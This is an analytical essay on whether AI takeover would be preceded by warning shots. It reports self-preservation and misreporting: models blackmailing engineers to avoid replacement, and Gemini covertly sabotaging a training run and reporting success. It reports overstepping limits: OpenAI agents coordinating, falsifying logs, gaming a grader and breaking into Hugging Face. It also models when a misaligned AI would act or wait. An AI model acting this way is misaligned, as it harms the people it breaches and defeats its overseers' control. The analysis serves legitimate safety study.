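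Go also gives a crude test of the guess about person-years. AlphaGo beat one of the best players alive five months after it beat a European champion. The paper on AlphaGo had 20 authors. If all 20 had worked on nothing else during those months, that would come to about 8 person-years, well within Byrnes's range.

The order of events supports Byrnes's forecast less well. AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games and then improved by playing itself, beat Lee Sedol 19 months before DeepMind published the version that learned without human games. By then, everyone who followed Go knew that machines could beat the best humans. Go is also unusually well suited to such a learner, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules always determine who won.

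### Would it work badly for a good while?

Herd, who once worked in a laboratory that built detailed models of the cortex, replied in a comment on the essay that copying cortical learning would probably take a lot of work and experimentation. He saw no reason to expect the result to run far more efficiently than a language model, because the cortex evolved to run on biological tissue, while engineers designed language models for computer chips. He asked Byrnes to consider whether such systems would work badly for long enough that their developers would think seriously about the danger.

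Byrnes agreed that early versions would work badly. Researchers have been working on the algorithm for decades, he wrote, and are still in that stage. He also expects them to get it running efficiently on chips while it is still a toy. So the two men disagree mainly about whether anyone will care about the algorithm while it still works badly. If only its few developers know about it, only they can take warning from its failures, and they are also the people most likely to explain those failures as bugs.

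Another commenter argued that the overlap should be substantial because evolution works by small improvements, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build an AI comparable to an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the rest. Somebody else objected that researchers would not find the parts in the order they evolved. A person who takes a modern steam engine apart and copies it piece by piece may have no working engine until the last piece is in place.

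Suppose there are 20 parts and each takes 5 person-years to discover. If the system becomes useful after 10 of them, 50 person-years of work remain, which is more than Byrnes guesses. If it becomes useful only after 18, 10 person-years remain. Nobody knows how many parts the system needs before it beats a language model at something people want, and that matters more than the total number of parts.

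### Six months to a few years

In the most detailed reply, the commenter expects a takeoff of "more like 6 months to a few years", depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. The commenter is apparently Ryan Greenblatt, because the comment links to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025) as the commenter's own post, and Greenblatt published that post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

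He accepts that a different kind of AI might arrive. But he expects a worse version of it, using a very large number of chips, to come first and take over big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He argues that a simple core doesn't imply quick results. A 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet they took many years to develop.

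Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to an extreme case in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks, ahead of any larger group. That estimate does not cover Byrnes's whole forecast, which allows two years. Greenblatt puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress at 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and at 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. All three figures are rough personal estimates.

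His slower takeoff might not leave enough time either, since six months is only half the year that people might need to respond.

### Mixing in imitation

Greenblatt also doubts that developers would make the new system start from nothing. Nearly any kind of AI can combine imitation with learning by trial and error, so developers could train an early, inefficient version on the same large body of human text that language models use. It would become useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, and the public would have longer to watch it improve.

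Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder understanding. He imagines Alice with an added brain module that makes her say whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation, and he thinks she would understand less as a result. A system that relied on such a module would probably be no better than a language model, so his forecast would not cover it. The forecast concerns only what happens after a system does impressive things that language models cannot.

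Alice's case is weak evidence of what engineers would do, because they could switch the module off. AlphaGo learned first by imitation and then improved through self-play, and it beat every earlier Go program. The text and data centres already exist, so at least one developer would surely try the same with a new algorithm. It is uncertain whether this would work, but Byrnes's answer gives little reason to think it would fail.

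### A bottleneck of the right kind

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects a gradual path to name an obstacle that would hold the system back for years. It would have to keep the system from being superhuman while still leaving it useful, and last through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He says he can't think of one. He adds that researchers who get stuck on details can consult some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

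**Computing power.** Greenblatt names this factor. The first useful version might already do some tasks better than people, but need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. Closing that gap by improving the algorithm could be slow. Byrnes's February 2026 post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes estimates that language models' efficiency doubles every 8 months, triples every year or quadruples every year. At those rates, a 1,000-fold gain takes between 5 and 7 years.

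Byrnes replies that progress has been slow because language models depend on data and computing power, so a brain-like learner would not repeat the pattern. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives this some support by pointing out that what people call algorithmic progress includes better data as well as better algorithms. A system that needed little human text would gain less from cleaner text, and its progress would not have to wait for it.

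Developers can also compensate for an inefficient algorithm by buying more computing power. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* describes how KataGo, an open-source program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. DeepMind had reached superhuman play years earlier without those savings because it had enough chips.

So computing power is a bottleneck only if the first useful version already uses most of what its developer can get. Greenblatt's figures give an idea of the size of the effect. He measures ability in standard deviations, a unit of spread in which someone 2 above the median is in roughly the top 2% of a field. Going from there to strongly superhuman, about 7.5 above the median, is a climb of 5.5. If each tenfold increase in effective computation adds $b$, the whole climb takes a factor of

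$$M = 10^{5.5/b}.$$

Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Greenblatt estimates in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that recent progress has multiplied it by about 15 each year. The waits below assume that rate, with no speedup from AI research.

| Gain per tenfold increase | Factor needed | Wait with no spare chips | Wait with 1,000 times as many chips to hand |
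|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (his guess for AI near the level of top humans) | 38,000 | 3.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 (low estimate for AlphaGo Zero) | 560 | 2.3 years | None |
| 4 (high estimate for AlphaGo Zero) | 24 | 1.1 years | None |

The estimates for AlphaGo Zero come from eyeballing a graph of one training run, which can make progress look faster than it is. Greenblatt gets a similar range, perhaps 2 to 6, from the relation between brain size and IQ in people. If a brain-like learner improves at such rates and starts on a few chips, a big company could eliminate the wait by giving it 1,000 times as many at once.

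Memory requirements may rule out the version of the forecast that needs the least hardware. One commenter put the number of connections in a human brain at about 100 trillion. At one byte each, the learner would need 100 terabytes, the memory of some 3,000 top gaming chips. Even with one-hundredth as many connections and a quarter of a byte for each, it would need 250 gigabytes, or about eight such chips. Ten H100s could hold 250 gigabytes but not 100 terabytes. The comparison between connections and bytes is very loose, though, and a group that needed 1,000 chips could still escape public notice.

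**Data.** A shortage of human text would slow a language model far more than a learner that explores for itself. Byrnes suggests a minimal training environment made up of some existing simulations, in which the system can move about and stack blocks, and free access to the internet. Another commenter pointed out that a human brain also depends on years of teaching by adults, and that no feral child has become a brilliant scientist. This is a good reason to think that training would take effort, but the learner would not obviously stall at the level of a competent office worker, because it could still learn more from the books and videos that got it that far.

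In two years, researchers could do 52 two-week training runs one after another, but only four six-month runs. If they learned something only twice a year, they could easily get stuck at a stage where the system is useful but flawed. Byrnes answers that nobody would put up with six-month runs when a few months of engineering could shorten them, and that researchers would do this engineering early. That is likely if the training can be divided among many chips. More chips would help much less if the system has to gain its experience in sequence, as a child does.

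**Experiments in the real world.** A learner studying how to grow wheat can read every book on farming in a day, but a field gives it only one harvest a year. A thousand fields would give it a thousand harvests in a year, but they wouldn't show what a fertiliser does to the soil over ten years. This obstacle does keep a useful system from being superhuman, at least at farming. Byrnes concedes that a superintelligence would not know things it had no way to find out. But AI research happens mostly on computers, where experiments are quick, so slow farming experiments would not delay rapid self-improvement by much.

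Of the four, only computing power seems able to delay the whole system for years, and only if the first useful version were very large. Byrnes's forecast therefore depends far more on his estimate that one gaming chip is enough than on his claim that the algorithm is simple.

### What language models have shown so far

Byrnes's claim that language models cannot do everything people do is specific enough to be proved wrong. He predicts that even 25 years from now, no group of them will write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. A commenter called this an insane standard because hardly any humans could meet it. Byrnes answered that it was an example of something AI clearly could not do yet, not a definition of intelligence.

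Nothing through 2026 has settled whether Byrnes is right. Luna, the agent that ran a shop in San Francisco, lost money and forgot its own policies. Byrnes would expect this, and so would someone who thought language models were two years from running shops well. It is harder for him to explain why models are completing longer tasks and scoring better on tests, but these gains don't refute a claim about where progress will stop.

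The advance casts more doubt on his statement that language models get their power almost entirely from imitation. A reader's reply to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* credits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers for abilities in advanced mathematics, programming and tool use that were far beyond GPT-4. When a commenter raised this kind of training in 2025, Byrnes said his argument needed only the weaker claim that imitation had supplied the power up to 2024. That is fair, but if reinforcement learning keeps extending what language models can do, a system that began with imitation may be the first to far surpass people, as happened in Go.

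Greenblatt treats the huge investment in AI as weak evidence against the old picture of a small team and a sudden leap. That picture gave no reason to expect such investment before the leap, whereas a gradual picture did. He thinks the investment favours the gradual picture by about two to one, which would lower the probability of a sudden leap from 50% to 33%, or from 95% to about 90%.

The success of language models is almost no evidence about whether a simpler algorithm remains to be found. It could even make such an algorithm harder to anticipate. Each improvement in language models raises the level a rival must reach before anyone pays attention, so the rival would be closer to superhuman when it first did something noteworthy. But better language models could also narrow the gap between existing AI and a new kind, so that the new kind changed less when it arrived. Which effect is larger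 depends on how capable language models become.

Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI is 5 to 25 years away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Language models of the current type are nine years old, so the rule gives even odds of an equally big advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. The rule is for people who know nothing else about the subject, but it shows that needing a breakthrough doesn't guarantee a long wait.

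On these dates, the interval in Byrnes's forecast could be long, because chatbots have already failed in public and rapid self-improvement might not start until the 2030s or 2040s. But the failures would come from a different kind of AI than the one that poses the danger. People who had spent a decade learning to manage forgetful AI agents that run shops would have learned little about a system that forgets nothing and has never dealt with customers.

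He also fears that they would draw the wrong conclusion. Researchers who want to replace language models already describe their work as a way to make AI more controllable and robust. When campaigners attack language models as dangerous, these researchers can sincerely agree and ask for their support, although Byrnes considers this research the most dangerous in the field.

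## Misaligned systems that act before they can succeed

Byrnes's learner would give no warning because hardly anyone would use it while it was weak. But language-model agents are already widely used, so one with unwanted goals might reveal them by trying to gain power before it could succeed. A failed attempt would be better evidence of danger than Claudius's onion contract or Yue's deleted email, because making the system more competent could make the problem worse.

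At least one minor case has occurred. An OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a charting library, and the maintainer rejected it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. The agent attempted this coercion publicly, though it stood to gain only the acceptance of its code.

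### Telling an attempt from a mistake

Suppose the staff of a town library find that the agent maintaining their computers has given itself an administrator account. The agent may have misread the rule against creating accounts while trying to install an update that required one. Or it may have read in the librarian's email that the library was about to switch to a rival product and wanted a way to stay, and the log would show the same action in either case.

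When Lynch and colleagues judge a case like this in a simulation, they look at what the model seemed to believe, what else it could have done, what it wrote in its reasoning, and how it behaved in slightly different versions of the scenario. They treat the written reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what drove the model. The library could test a different version of the scenario by restoring the agent to the previous day and deleting the email about the rival. If the agent creates the account only when it has seen the email, and hides the account from the staff, a misread rule is a poor explanation.

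In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) expects the public to react in much the same way to a death whether a malicious or an incompetent AI caused it. But greater ability would correct only the misreading, while an agent that wanted to stay would get better at hiding the account.

### Why a system might act too early

titotal argues that if many AI systems were secretly planning to take over, the first to attack would be the one that most overestimated its chances. It would probably fail, and its failure would expose the others. The essay's title refers to a video of an online game in which a player called Leeroy Jenkins charges in while his team is still planning, and gets everyone killed.

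titotal imagines 1,000 such systems, each guessing how many years of preparation it needs. The right answer is 10. The guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds lie between 8 and 12. The first attack comes from the system with the lowest guess, which among 1,000 systems is usually more than three standard deviations below the average. In the simulations, the first attack most often came after about 3.8 years with 1,000 systems and after 7.5 years with only 10.

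Each guess is as likely to be too low as too high, so the chance that none of $n$ systems attacks early is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n,$$

which is 1 in 8 for three systems and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. An attack that came a month early might still succeed, so not every early attack would be a useful warning.

In a more realistic version, developers release better systems over five years. The preparation a system needs falls from 10 years to 1, and its guesses become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years too early. If the preparation time falls steadily, no system is ready before about year 6, so the median first attack gives people roughly four years' notice. titotal warns against taking such numbers seriously.

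The argument requires only that a few systems be badly overconfident. titotal's examples of overconfident AI come from ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The essay's examples of foolish people are less dated. Pierre Curie, who won a Nobel Prize in physics, was fooled by a fraudulent psychic. People can be brilliant in one field and have terrible judgement in another, and the same may be true of AI. An agent could be very good at breaking into computers but very bad at predicting what a bank does when money goes missing.

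A system might also act early because it expects its developer to replace or retrain it. Let $p$ be its chance of success now, $P$ its chance once it is stronger, and $s$ the chance that its goals survive until then. If a failed attempt would cost it everything, it does better to act now when

$$p > sP.$$

Suppose a misaligned system has a 2% chance of succeeding if it acts now and would have a 90% chance later. If it thinks its goals have a 1% chance of surviving until then, waiting gives it only a 0.9% chance of success, so it should act now even though it will almost certainly fail. If it thinks they have a 10% chance, waiting raises its chance of success to 9%, so it should wait. Developers replace their models often, which favours early attempts, but a system that expects its successor to share its goals has much less reason to hurry.

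### Why a system might wait

Carlsmith expects visible misconduct to become rarer as systems improve, and also says the visible stage might be very short or might not happen at all. Understanding why power is useful may take much the same kind of thinking as understanding why it is bad to get caught. If so, a system that has just become able to want power will soon be able to hide that it wants it, even if AI in general is improving slowly.

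Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar point by separating three abilities: taking over, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually, but if systems can deceive people and judge their chances before they are able to take over, none will try to take over until it is likely to win. He compares this to a mutiny in which the crew keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain may get no warning even though discontent has been growing for months.

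*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes how training could encourage such patience. Its example is a hypothetical system called Alex that understands how its designers train it and how they think. While people control its rewards, Alex does best by appearing safe at all times and deceiving people where their judgement is poor.

Concealment may not require planning. Carlsmith cites a project in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms multiplied. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it multiplied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop multiplying during the test and start again afterwards. They were far too simple to think about getting caught, but selection produced the same behavior.

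titotal's model also has a version in which patience wins. If developers release systems over 50 years, the preparation time starts at 100 years and the early systems' errors are fairly small, then even the most overconfident early system is still preparing when a later one attacks successfully. When titotal cut the starting time to 70 years, a premature attack came first again. The result therefore depends on how large the early errors are compared with the speed of progress, and nobody has measured either for this purpose.

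### If the systems are alike

In these models, each system makes mistakes independently of the others. But Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, expects the AI systems in use at any time to be about equally aligned or misaligned. Many will be copies of one model, and new models made by further training an old one will mostly keep its goals. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could also pass on its goals deliberately. If all the systems have similar goals, they can wait and act together when people can no longer undo the damage.

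Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagrees. He expects developers to train models differently for different tasks, which he thinks could strongly affect how each model behaves. He also points out that people are very similar to one another, yet they often fail to cooperate, and some try to deceive others and get caught. Hubinger replies that AI systems will be much more alike than people are.

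Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this. If each system has a chance $p$ of acting early and $n$ systems behave independently, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent systems acts before it can succeed is about 99.996%. The chance falls to about 9.6% if the systems come from 10 independent families whose members all act alike, and to 1% if all 1,000 are copies that always act alike.

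None of these figures is a forecast, because the 1% is invented and the real chance would vary with a system's abilities and how long it had been in use. The formula also counts attempts that succeed and attempts that nobody notices, neither of which would give a warning.

The extreme cases are unrealistic too. Copies of a model do not always act alike, because they receive different instructions and their output is partly random. Lynch and colleagues put Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through the same simulated scenario 20 times. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 runs, interfered openly in 8 and did as it was told in 1. If the 1% describes such variation between runs, 1,000 copies are nearly certain to produce at least one attempt. If it is the chance that the model has a trait that would make every copy act early, the chance of any attempt stays at 1%.

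Systems could also share a flaw but act on it independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common training method has given all of them unwanted goals, and that in this case each has a 10% chance of acting early. Each system's overall chance of acting early is still 1%. If the unwanted goals exist, at least one attempt among 1,000 systems is almost certain. The overall chance of an attempt is only about 10% because in the other 90% of cases there are no unwanted goals to warn about. Similar goals therefore reduce the chance of a warning much less than similar timing does.

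Shah quantified his expectations, assuming that abilities improve without sudden jumps and that nobody has solved the problem by the time systems capable of each kind of harm are doing a significant amount of work.

| Scale of the event | One of Shah's examples | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
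| Comparable to a crime | An AI that runs a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage | An AI blows up an enemy building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed takeover | An AI tries to take over the world and people stop it | 20% |

The dispute is partly about what counts as a warning. Shah counts anything that could bring experts to agree, including a discovery in a laboratory. Hubinger counts only obvious real-world harm from a model that was trying to avoid detection, and he expects no such warning about deception. Shah, Hubinger and Kokotajlo all accept that the first takeover attempt may succeed. Kokotajlo thinks this matters greatly because he expects smaller events to increase caution only moderately, whereas Shah expects them to increase it a lot.

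### What the experiments found

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. As Nolan (2025) describes in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model could accept the replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

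Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. VentureBeat reported blackmail rates of 65% to 96% for the leading models. In a more extreme scenario, a model could let an executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Most models would cancel the alert when they faced replacement and the executive's plans conflicted with their goals.

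Anthropic largely accepted the obvious objection that the scenarios were contrived. It had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and noted that real work usually offers other options, such as raising the matter with someone. It called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent in an ordinary office would blackmail anyone. They are better evidence that models from different developers had a similar weakness, which gives Hubinger's view some support.

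A person had also supplied some of the motive. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that giving a model an explicit long-term goal was the main cause of scheming in its tests. With such a goal, four models schemed in 74% to 81% of cases. They included o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both old by then. These results are weak evidence that a model would form such a goal by itself, but they show what it may do with a goal it has been given, and customers often give agents goals.

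Anthropic later investigated why its models had resorted to blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that safety training had consisted mostly of chat, with almost no practice at using tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model apparently treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved like the AI characters it had read about. This makes the blackmail look less like a settled desire to survive, but an agent that acts out such a story with a real email account can still do harm.

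heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. But a perfect score can be misleading. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled the test, its measured misconduct fell, but separate audits of its behaviour found no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

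Other training did carry over. Kutasov and colleagues taught a model to give people thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, in ordinary chats that looked nothing like the test. This cut misconduct in the test about as much as training on the lookalike scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better in the audits. So when visible misconduct disappears, an outsider who sees only the test score can't tell whether the cause is gone or just harder to find.

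*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to frontier AI development, claims that developers usually retrain a model until the bad behaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. By contrast, when a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable causes and redesign it. Kutasov and colleagues' work is a partial counterexample, since they looked for the cause and found a plausible one.

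The newer experiments by Lynch and colleagues are closer to the clumsy attempt that titotal has in mind. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. Its team is about to train a model in a way that Gemini believes will leave the model unable to withdraw its consent. Gemini has objected twice, and the project leader has overruled it and restricted where it can post.

In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in detail, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the job, its coworkers would restart it. Instead, it planted a file of zeros where the training program would look for its data, so the job seemed to run normally but did not make the intended change. It then reported success. When the project leader asked detailed questions before release, Gemini admitted what it had done and that it had deliberately hidden it.

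Among the other 11 models, Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once in 20 runs, and the remaining ten never did in 200. Many of them interfered without permission but told the team. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would provoke misconduct and developed this one mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested it had done so in 12 of its 20 runs. This makes both good and bad behaviour weaker evidence of what the models would do in real work.

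### The range of ability that would produce a warning

A system makes a visible attempt to gain power only if it understands its situation well enough to see that power would help and can carry out a plan of several steps. It must also be bad at predicting whether people will notice or be able to stop it, unless it has so little to lose that it acts anyway. A less capable system's failures are ordinary accidents, and a more capable one waits or succeeds.

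Gemini's sabotage shows that systems can fall within the range, at least in simulations where researchers supply the conflict. Gemini predicted that open resistance would fail and found a subtler method, but a few direct questions exposed it. The evidence from real work is harder to interpret, because people dispute whether agents that have broken into real companies had unwanted goals or were just pursuing badly designed tasks.

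*If Anyone Builds It* predicts that any warning will come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence, and says that developers could then blame the failure on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, for example, developers might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. They could make the same excuse for a clumsy bid for power, which is a good reason to establish whether the system knew what it was doing.

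Misaligned systems are much more likely to make small attempts than large ones. An agent that lies to avoid being replaced or moves some money risks little, and it may need only a few minutes without supervision. A takeover needs far more preparation, and a system that failed would not get another chance, so even a slightly patient system has good reason to wait. The most likely source of a warning is therefore an agent about as capable as the best agents of 2026 that has been given real tools but is still a poor judge of what people will notice.

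The time such a warning would leave depends on how long systems stay in this range. Byrnes's learner might pass through it in a single training run, before anyone put it to use. Language models might stay in it for several releases. If they stayed for two years and people needed one year to respond, only an attempt in the first year would come early enough. Developers also train each new model against the misconduct they caught in the last one, so visible attempts could stop well before the two years ended.

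## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the response to it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond limits they had recognised, tried to fool the program that marked their work, and broke into Hugging Face's computers. They did to a real company some of what Lynch and colleagues had seen only in simulations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

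The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential details. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the METR report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

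### An exam with impossible questions

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its models could be, so it tested them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

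Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. The test's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

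OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they all fetched software from the same internal server. On 8 July some stuck agents found that they could leave messages there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents did not need to attack anyone. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that within four hours they found a cheat that let them work out the flag for any task, and that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted these flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive this second check, which OpenAI was not running.

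Hugging Face hosts data from many AI tests, so the agents looked there for clues. On 10 July one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet. The next day the agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, eventually on 41 of them. They also copied private data and source code.

OpenAI says the main cause was agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions. METR thinks most were more interested in how the marking worked. It used an AI model to classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and about 60 were classed as mainly seeking information about the marking and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The split is rough because METR had little time to check the model's work.

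The attack ended partly by luck. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Fifty-five days of signs inside OpenAI

The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind the attack, although Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The company also reported the attack to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

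On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm alerted OpenAI to odd activity on its own servers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

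It had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on the shared server asking other agents for a missing file.
- By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet without permission. Around then, an internal team noticed both this and the messages.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
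- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The people leading the July repair did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. About 55 days passed between the team's observation in late May and the discovery on 20 July. The June alert came 14 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. If recognition took 55 days inside the company that had built the agents and kept their logs, a recognition time $r$ of three months for governments and the public looks optimistic.

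OpenAI would probably have found part of this even if the agents had left Hugging Face alone, because the alarm on 19 July concerned its own network. But the public probably would not have heard about it. On 26 May, agents in a separate experiment had used exposed logins to create material on Hugging Face's site, and the public learned of that only after the July attack. On 6 July, OpenAI did tell the maker of the server software about a security flaw. Companies have an established process for reporting software flaws, but they had no process for reporting that a thousand agents had started talking to each other.

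### Expert hackers with poor judgement

The agents hacked very well but made some poor decisions. The clearest was their mistake about the marking. OpenAI says their efforts to get round it did not improve their scores. They also made confident predictions from very little data about when their computers would reset. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent.

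The agents trusted one another too readily. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure outside the task, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents could lead each other into actions they would otherwise have avoided.

The agents' memory was also limited, but they found ways around this. A reset could wipe an agent's recent memory, so some kept backup notes on the message board. One agent that was running low on its computing budget passed its findings to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer went on to organise hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of OpenAI's server. The board had become a persistent memory that nobody had designed,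 and it made the group much less forgetful than any single agent. The forgetfulness of individual agents is therefore a poor guide to how long the limits on AI will last.

The reports also describe problems with the agents' goals, and OpenAI names four patterns: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that rates of this kind of probing and of serious unauthorised communication rose over one training run that contributed to the research model. Because developers reuse training methods, the finding is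 also relevant to later systems.

Early press coverage made the agents sound more innocent than they appear in METR's transcripts. In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune (2026), which reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may be right, since the agents were after information and did little deliberate damage.

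Such doubts stopped few agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. METR describes one that refused entirely. In about 1,300 transcripts, it found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

The agents also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained such changes, all of them small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the marking program. METR found little sign that they aimed to deceive people, but this finding is less reliable because METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material.

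The break-in was unstaged misaligned behaviour, the strongest of the four kinds of evidence. The agents sought access mainly to pass a test, which is much less than a bid for lasting power. But the break-in shows that an ordinary goal can lead agents to seek credentials and control of other people's computers.

### A failure the public was not meant to see

Herd expects people to be frightened by clumsy agents they encounter at work and at home, but the research model had no such users. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff worked with it, and OpenAI never intended to release it. This failure of an internal frontier model became visible because the agents happened to choose a victim that kept good logs and published what it found.

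OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the public would have seen much less of this behaviour in its products. When OpenAI tested models with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that is right, customers see each model's best behaviour, while the developer runs it with fewer restraints and more computing power. A fall in public failures would then be weak evidence of what was happening in the laboratory.

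The break-in fits Byrnes's forecast no better. The agents were language models, and their developer had weeks of signs that they were getting out of control but failed to connect them.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it "might be the last one we get". Other incidents, most of them smaller, came to light soon afterwards.

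| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | From May 2026 | August 2026 | Blocked tasks and a shared server |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Impossible tasks, weak isolation and training that rewarded cheating |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Wrongly configured tests |
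| An OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September 2026 | By 25 September 2026 | A gap in internet filtering |

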